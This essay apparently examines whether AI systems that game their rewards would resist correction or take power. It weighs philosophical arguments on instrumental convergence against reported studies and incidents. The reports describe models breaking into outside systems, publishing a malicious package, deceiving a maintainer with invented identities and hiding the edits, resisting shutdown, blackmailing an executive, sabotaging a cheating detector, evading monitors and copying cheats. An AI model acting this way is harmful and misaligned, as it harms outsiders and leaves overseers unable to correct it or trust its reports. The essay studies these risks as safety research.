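The plan may backfire if the system also has aims that are hard to satisfy. Mallen imagines a system whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once it has the reward that satisfies the easy ones, the ambitious motives may drive nearly everything it does, although it would still be wary of losing that reward. He notes that feeding people who oppose a government can likewise make the government less secure, because they then have more time to organise.

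Reviewers of Mallen's draft disagreed most about whether a satisfied system would still work hard. A system that gets nearly full reward whatever it produces may give up sooner when its code keeps failing. Extra training might restore its effort, but might also teach it to want more than the developer can easily provide. Mallen adds that if giving a system this reward makes it much lazier, this is some evidence that it wasn't pursuing reward single-mindedly enough to take over to get it. He also thinks the reward could improve work that is hard to check, such as safety research. A system still seeking reward has less reason to help when the developer isn't watching or when it can get reward elsewhere. One that already has its reward might be free to concentrate on the work, if it otherwise wants to help.

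Mallen doesn't expect that giving AI systems what they want will keep working as they become far more powerful than people, since a system that is almost certain to succeed in taking control has little to lose by trying. He thinks the approach is mainly useful for getting honest help with safety research from earlier systems that can't yet take control. Even then, satisfied systems would probably misbehave less often in ways that people can see, so people would have less evidence of the danger from later ones. Mallen considers this a significant drawback but thinks the benefits outweigh it.

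## Whether the usefulness of power shows that agents will seize it

A gamer can gain by resisting correction if it cares about enough future reward and has a good enough chance of success. This doesn't show that real gamers would resist, let alone seize control of everything that might threaten their reward. Most people would benefit from more power but never try to seize it. Several philosophers have therefore challenged the inference from what would help an agent to what it will do.

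### From useful to likely

Thorstad finds two separate claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, and adds a third that he thinks the case for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

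Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow makes a similar point about the drawbacks of seeking power. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have told him that a superintelligent AI would face much smaller drawbacks in getting power. He replies that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the AI's desires.

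Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but hardly a threat. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to be one. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, the agent gives that harm some weight but values something else so much that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm.

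Thorstad sees little evidence that training will produce either. In a well-known example by Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, it refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He concludes that language models understand much of what a badly stated goal leaves out. Many examples of goals that go wrong in new situations come from much simpler systems, such as a program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

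The refusal is good evidence that the model understands the request but weaker evidence of its motives, because a model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation. The models that METR found rewriting their own scoring code were language models too, and they could presumably have explained why a developer wouldn't want that. Still, rewriting a test is far less harmful than giving everyone cancer, and Thorstad is right that no known example of misalignment comes close to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

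### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to support the argument with mathematics. It proves that, for most goals, agents do better by keeping their options open. Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that trained models do not optimize for reward.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or walk into a hall. The hall leads to a library and a workshop, and the robot must stay in whichever it enters. Being off, in the library or in the workshop is worth 1, 2 or 3 points per step, in some order, and the hall is worth nothing. Being off is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is best in the other four, so a patient robot stays on in those four. If the hall led to ten rooms, it would stay on in ten out of every eleven orders.

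Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*$ is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in s already, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. In the two-room example, being off has a power of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The hall has a power of about 2.67, because the robot can choose the better of two rooms.

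The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the agent can't reach either set of futures any other way. Then the first action is best under at least as many ways of shuffling rewards among the states as the second action is. An agent that has shut down has only one future, so staying on is best under most shufflings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the analysis to agents that don't choose perfectly.

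Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and a robot that wants to save whales seeks power in this sense too. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents will gather resources at the expense of others.

He also doubts that counting futures reveals much about behaviour. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and from which it can never leave. If there are 100 dreams and only ten rooms, the best state is a dream in 100 out of 110 cases. Either most agents would choose Dreamland, which would solve the problem, or a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much the same and ignore how many there are. But in that case, it is unclear why the number of rooms should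 matter.

Thorstad's last objection is that agents don't get their values by shuffling them among outcomes. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those two outcomes would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. He thinks the same holds for an AI that can learn about morality from reasonably good training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function only sometimes describes what a trained agent wants.

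These objections seem strong against the claim that most AI systems would take over the world, but they give less support to the correction premise, which fails if an agent merely avoids being shut down or changed.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that nobody knows anything about what she wants. He treats her desires as drawn at random, with how much she values one possible world independent of how much she values another. Given any two plans, such as gathering resources and doing nothing, she is then equally likely to prefer either.

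When Sia has more than two options, he finds three biases, each a tendency to choose an option more often than she would by picking at random.

- She favours acts whose results are more predictable.
- She tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she can either choose between two prizes later, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Only one of the three possible results involves changing her desires, so if all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.
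- She favours choices that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, today's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

None of these is a bias towards survival or wealth. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which offers her the same choice again if she lives. Playing roulette gives her more possible choices, so if her desires are random, they tend to favour it. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

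The bias towards keeping desires is also open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* goes further. It questions what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and argues that the main philosophical accounts of promotion don't support the claim that nearly every agent has reason to gather extreme amounts of resources.

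A reader commenting on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected to comparing whole plans. Any two plans may be equally likely to turn out best, the reader argued, yet nearly all the best plans might begin with gaining power.

For example, an agent might have ten days to push a marker along a line, moving it one step left or right each day. It could instead spend the first day building a lever that makes each later push a hundred times as strong. Half of all agents want the marker as far left as possible, and half want it as far right as possible. Half would rather push right for ten days without the lever than build it and push left for nine, and the other half prefer the reverse. But every agent's best plan begins with building the lever, because it can then move the marker 900 steps in its preferred direction instead of 10.

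The example depends on the agents having orderly desires. If an agent valued each final position at random, the lever would be no help, because the marker can end in 11 places without it and only ten with it. Another reader raised this problem, arguing that real agents should value similar worlds similarly. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem about catastrophe also assumes independence, and that assumption seems no more realistic here.

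Gallow replied to the first reader that two of his biases would have opposite effects. More plans begin with gaining power, but those plans may also be less predictable. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. A more basic worry is that random desires may be the wrong starting point, since the goals that matter are those that training produces.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to make the argument without assuming random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve and people might cancel it first, that risk lowers the agent's prospects, whatever the goal is. This holds only if the agent is sure of its goal and sees no value in people correcting its mistakes. Clark accepts that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its strength.

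### Why the prediction is better near absolute power

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes it could bring about, including gambles between them, and proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose a strictly wider range. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same future as if it had died, or it could choose a different future.

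But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and in those cases there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose an agent faces a lottery over ten outcomes and can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table uses Tarsney's formulas to show each option's value to two agents that rate every outcome either 0 or 1.

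| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome three times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine outcomes out of ten | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Happy with only one outcome out of ten | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the fussy agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Predicting an agent's choice therefore requires knowing something about its desires. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can avoid this problem.

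The prediction is much stronger for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent of the kind Tarsney studies wanted, it could do no better than that, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He expects most agents with a good chance of getting such power to be tempted, unless they are already well satisfied or would have to give up a great deal to try. The thesis may predict little in a world of many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for complete control.

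He adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. But a gamer and its principal cannot both have complete power over a repair once they disagree about it, because the gamer can keep its exploit only if the principal fails to remove it.

### A gamer with no scruples

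Gallow and Tarsney both ask what to expect from an agent whose goals nobody knows. A gamer is easier to predict because, by the motive premise, it wants its reward. We can therefore see that losing an exploit would be bad for it without averaging over every possible desire.

The motive premise also removes Thorstad's main defence. He refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other people, but a gamer in the strict sense gives the principal's loss no weight. If it is equally indifferent to everyone else, the hopeful argument already assumes the most extreme form of the catastrophic underweighting that Thorstad wants evidence for. An optimist can't consistently claim that indifference keeps the gamer from seeking to do harm and that concern for others keeps it from seizing control.

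Indifferent agents often behave well for reasons other than moral scruples, as Carlsmith shows in a 2025 essay on when an AI would rationally seize power. He considers an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with a 50% chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants money she would have to spend on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Even without the moral objection, she might decide to keep her job.

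The same could be true of an indifferent gamer that has a short horizon, little chance of success or good rewards for honest work. But this protection weakens as the gamer becomes more capable. Carlsmith points out that an AI that could take over the world easily, and in many different ways, would hardly need to worry about failure, so even a slight preference for having taken over, compared with its best alternative, would be enough. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI will be in this position if progress is very fast, but far from certain, because other powerful AI systems might keep it in check. If an optimist relies on the gamer's indifference, the damage is therefore limited mainly by the gamer's weakness or satisfaction, rather than by its lack of ill will.

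### How strong the scruples would have to be

The other way to avoid the problem is to give the agent gaming the metric some moral scruples, which needn't be strong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without destroying its rivals, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of their people.

The software agent example shows what giving modest weight to the principal's interests can do. The agent's reward was 6 for honest work, 10 for rewriting the tests and 12 for also blocking any repair, while the principal got +10, −2 and −45 respectively. The table shows how the agent would score each action if it added a fraction w of the value to the principal to its own reward.

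| Weight w | Honest work | Rewrite the tests | Rewrite them and block repair | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 | Blocks repair |
| 0.2 | 8 | 9.6 | 3 | Rewrites the tests |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | −10.5 | Works honestly |

With any weight between about 0.05 and 0.33, the agent games its tests but lets the principal repair them. Optimists will probably find this case the most attractive, because it fits both the cheating that developers have seen and the lack of any catastrophe so far.

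However, it makes the motive premise false, and the principal is now safe because the agent cares a little about the principal. The comparison with spammers and cobra breeders no longer helps, since that comparison was supposed to show that a gamer is fairly safe even if it doesn't care about the principal at all.

A larger reward also requires stronger scruples. If blocking repair gave the agent a reward of 30 instead of 12, perhaps because the exploit would last much longer, an agent with a weight of 0.2 would score it at 21 and block the repair. It would need a weight of about 0.44 to allow the repair. This is Thorstad's rapid swamping, and it could happen without any change in the agent's values. It is less likely if the agent's desire for reward is easy to satisfy, or if the agent treats some actions as forbidden regardless of the reward.

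An AI might also have scruples about people's welfare but none about taking away their control. Clark argues that an AI that cares about human welfare has no reason to destroy people but may still have a reason to weaken their power to overrule it. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of eight billion people, and 800 of them have the power to stop it. Even if manipulating those 800 destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in ten million. The AI might accept that loss to make its plans slightly more secure.

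Clark's argument assumes that the AI simply adds up welfare, that only the overseers suffer, and that the AI expects to learn nothing from them. The last assumption may matter most. An AI that thinks its overseers might catch its mistakes has a reason to protect their judgement, and this reason doesn't shrink as the population grows. An AI that cares only about gaming its metric has no such reason, because what its overseers call a mistake may be what earns the reward.

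A rule against particular actions leaves other actions open, and Carlsmith expects a very capable AI with many routes to power to find one that its scruples allow. An agent that refuses to lie might still stay silent while its principal makes a mistake, and one that refuses to disable a monitor might take on work that the monitor doesn't cover.

### Real systems with mixed motives

An optimist could instead say that real AI systems are neither purely indifferent nor reliably kind, which is quite likely. Developers train models to be helpful and honest as well as to score well, and the models learn from human writing that is full of moral judgements. GPT-4o's refusal to spread cancer probably reflects both kinds of training.

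The argument then depends on how the motives combine when the model could gain a lot of reward. Training could strengthen the scruples, but it could also weaken them wherever they reduce the model's reward. The late version of o3 usually kept or broke its promise depending on which it thought the grader rewarded, so any scruples it had were weak or easy to override. A model that seems considerate in ordinary use might be so only because it is doing what its grader happens to reward.

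Catching a system gaming its tests doesn't settle whether it would seize power. In the software example, it shows that the agent's weight on the principal's value is below a third, but not whether the weight is 0.2 or zero. An agent that can't yet block repair rewrites the tests at either weight. The difference in weight would affect its behavior only once it had a real chance to stop the principal from interfering.

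## What reward-hacking models have done when blocked, caught or told to stop

Since 2025, researchers have given AI models real chances to resist correction, mostly in simulations. In the summer of 2026, several models also attacked real people and companies during tests. Much of what these models did was damage caused while pursuing another goal, as the hopeful argument would lead us to expect. Cases where models hid what they had done or resisted correction are rarer and harder to interpret, but they matter more to the dispute.

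### Damage on the way to a flag

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models attacked outsiders during such exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

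- Claude Mythos 5 decided to steal passwords by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a disposable email service that let it register. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security firm's live database.
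- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into a neighbouring system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by accident and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work. The model tried seven more times to give up, but it also broke into a stranger's machine and read someone's personal information.

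Anthropic found that each model was still trying to solve its exercise, and saw no further goal or attempt to hide anything. This fits the motive premise, because the security firm's loss was worth nothing to Mythos 5. But it was mostly other people who limited the damage. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them.

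The models in these cases were assigned to break in, so they weren't simply gaming a metric. But Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training is the main reason some of its models are more prone than others to break out of their test environments, and one of its experiments supports this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing in July 2026. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that attack and ran eight ordinary Claude models through it. None attacked the simulated site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded hacking did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic tested only one such specially trained model and had made the break-in easy, but the difference is large.

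### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own excuse

Anthropic has withdrawn its July account, which accepted that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. The model had repeatedly written that it was in one. Such a belief would be the best defence of these models, because it would mean they thought nobody real was involved.

Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems for about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only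 a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It knew the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. When the researchers added a banner saying access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was harmless reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

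In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to study it. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as an alignment failure even when a model writes that nothing around it is real.

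None of this resembles a wish to do harm. Mythos 5 seems to have given very little weight to strangers' losses while its task was unfinished, and somewhat more to a plain statement that it had left the exercise. Opus 4.7 treated permission as important but hardly ever checked whether it had any.

### Concealment

The incident that Järviniemi and colleagues studied involved concealment. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

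In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

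The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's pursuit of its task, since nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. As in Atlanta's schools, the cover-up began when an outsider questioned the work, and it targeted someone whose approval the agent needed.

AISI also cautions that it saw only a few events, with some safety filters off, and that it can't be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

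Anthropic's PyPI case showed a fainter sign of concealment. Mythos 5 admitted that it might be doing real harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic describes the effect as small.

A model can also mislead its overseers without setting out to. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI case, because it took the talk of a simulation in the reasoning as a sign that nothing was wrong. When it saw the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The correction premise depends on the principal being able to notice a problem, and that ability failed here even though Anthropic found no plan to defeat it.

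### Stop messages, exits and blocks

Anthropic replayed the PyPI case from points near the harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. How well this worked depended on how recent the message was.

| Turns the model had taken since the message | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No message | 0% |

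Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a new instruction, but the instruction had less effect after the model had acted for a few turns. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

Letting a model quit also helped. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then quit every time within four turns of losing its target. In replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The incentive account predicts this result, because an agent that loses little by stopping has less reason to go on, but a model that simply follows instructions would do the same.

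A third test used a filter that blocks individual dangerous actions and tells the model why. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different way of doing the same thing, and the filter blocked it again. Mythos 5 did not attack the filter in any sophisticated way in these few replays. The reply to the hopeful argument predicts that an agent will act against the people or systems that could correct it, and Mythos 5's stubbornness about its task falls short of that.

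In the MJ Rathbun incident, which happened outside a test, an autonomous agent targeted a person who had blocked its work. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected the agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, according to Anthropic (2026). This is a single case, and a hostile article is a weak way to pressure someone.

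### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models resist shutdown. It gave 13 models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

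Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 was still at 67% when told to comply even if the shutdown interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Resistance disappeared when they told three leading models to give shutdown priority and to comply by continuing to request the next problem. It stayed at zero even when they added that a newer system would replace the model, which is when one would most expect to see an urge to survive. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, that this was a single study of a single task, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model out of 13.

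The DeepMind result is good evidence that these models had no strong wish to survive. It is less reassuring about models that game their reward, because the argument that they would resist shutdown doesn't depend on such a wish. Shutdown would have interrupted a task that the models were trying to finish, and several of them removed the obstacle, much as a model that games its reward might remove a threat to that reward. The results with clearer instructions show that the models gave an explicit order more weight than a few maths problems. Nobody has shown how they would weigh such an order against a much larger reward.

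A better-known experiment from 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, gave models the chance to resist shutdown through blackmail. Each model read fictional emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Over 100 trials each, Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail him in 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, while three other models did so in about 80%. Some acknowledged the ethical problem in their reasoning and went ahead. The obvious criticism is that the researchers designed the story to make blackmail an easy way to avoid shutdown.

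Later work gives some support to that criticism. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. The team also found that businesses almost never use such language.

The same article describes a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz that used no such language and still found resistance, this time on behalf of other models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for shutting down another model it had got on well with. Protecting that model earned it nothing, so a model that cared only about reward would have had no reason to do it. The result suggests that models have motives other than reward, and that some of these make correction harder.

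### What a model learns when training rewards cheating

The studies of shutdown used ordinary released models. Others have trained models to cheat and then looked for wider effects.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, published in August 2025, Taylor, Chua, Betley and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the grading of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained several models to imitate the examples. The models went on to game new tasks, and GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down. This suggests that learning to cheat on trivial tasks can make a model harmful in other ways. But these models learned by copying written examples, whereas in practice models learn to hack by trial and reward, and the researchers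 called for confirmation with more realistic tasks and methods.

Anthropic published evidence of models resisting correction in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing how to hack certain programming environments, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real environments of that kind, taken from the company's own production training. The model learned to hack, and at about the same time it began to misbehave more generally. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of trials. This is the clearest example here of a reward-hacking model resisting correction, since the program would have helped its developer catch cheating. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

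When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Their explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so training that reinforces cheating also reinforces the other conduct, unless the model has been told it may cheat. On this account, the harm comes from that association rather than from the exploit itself or a calculation about protecting future reward, so the motive premise can fail in a way that neither side of the dispute had in mind.

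The main doubt about the study is whether its set-up was typical, because the researchers told the model about the hacks and chose environments that allowed them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a separate attempt that included the open model Olmo 32b. It produced some seriously misaligned answers, but not consistently across training runs.

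Anthropic used 80 production environments that it knew to be hackable to train the version of Opus 4.8 that attacked the simulated Hugging Face. The model tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat on a task, yet it seemed well behaved wherever there was no clear grader. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or cared about reward beyond the current episode. That makes it close to the indifferent gamer of the hopeful argument, but it still worked against its monitors when they got in the way of a higher score.

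### Cheats that spread after someone catches them

Correction is also harder when many agents work together, because the others may learn from a cheat that someone has already caught. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six commercial models, most of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

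Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece marked accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised cheating by single agents to 44%, even though they had no example to copy. Team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence cheated 6% of the time.

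Many agents still copied a cheat after it was rejected. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when the file also recorded that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted or rejected. 20% of agents cheated after such a warning, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

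Agents cheated most when the shared file showed that cheating had succeeded, as a reward-seeker would. But they also copied rejected cheats, which reward-seeking explains less well. Vaid suggests that agents also learned a method from the file, since every honest solution failed the faulty test and the cheat was the only code there that passed. If so, keeping a caught cheat in the file may undo some of the benefit of catching it. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting the cheat would stop it from spreading.

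The experiments don't show a lasting change in the agents. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't cheat in any of the 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time.

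### Whether more capable models overreach more

Anthropic's simulations do not show each new model behaving worse than the last, as one might expect if capability makes resistance and overreach worthwhile. In one set, a model could finish an ordinary programming or data task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it worked in. Another set reproduced the faulty capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

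| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models and never tried to leave its sandbox, but it took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 did. In wider monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 overstepped in fewer than 0.01% of completions, always to finish the user's task. The newer models were also less prone to biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target is real. Anthropic tested this in simulated scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning, scoring the models from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 scored about 4 on average, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both scored under 2.

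Training seems to account for much of the difference. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them in environments with impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The company released the other version, partly because its staff found it much more usable, and now calls leaving out those environments a mistake. The effect of the training is encouraging because it means developers can reduce overreach while capability grows. The release also shows that a developer can pass over the safer of two models for commercial reasons, which is consistent with Grace's argument about buyers who tolerate side effects.

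One objection to all the simulated results is that the models may have known they were in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses readings of the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, a later version, during Anthropic's audits. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

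A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would elsewhere, which could distort the results. In the capture-the-flag simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains why newer models did better in simulations of the AISI incident.

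Real incidents largely avoid this problem, but they are few, and the models in them often wrote that they were in a test too. Anthropic's audits before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of anything as severe as the PyPI attack. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within the rules. It expects its tests still have other gaps.
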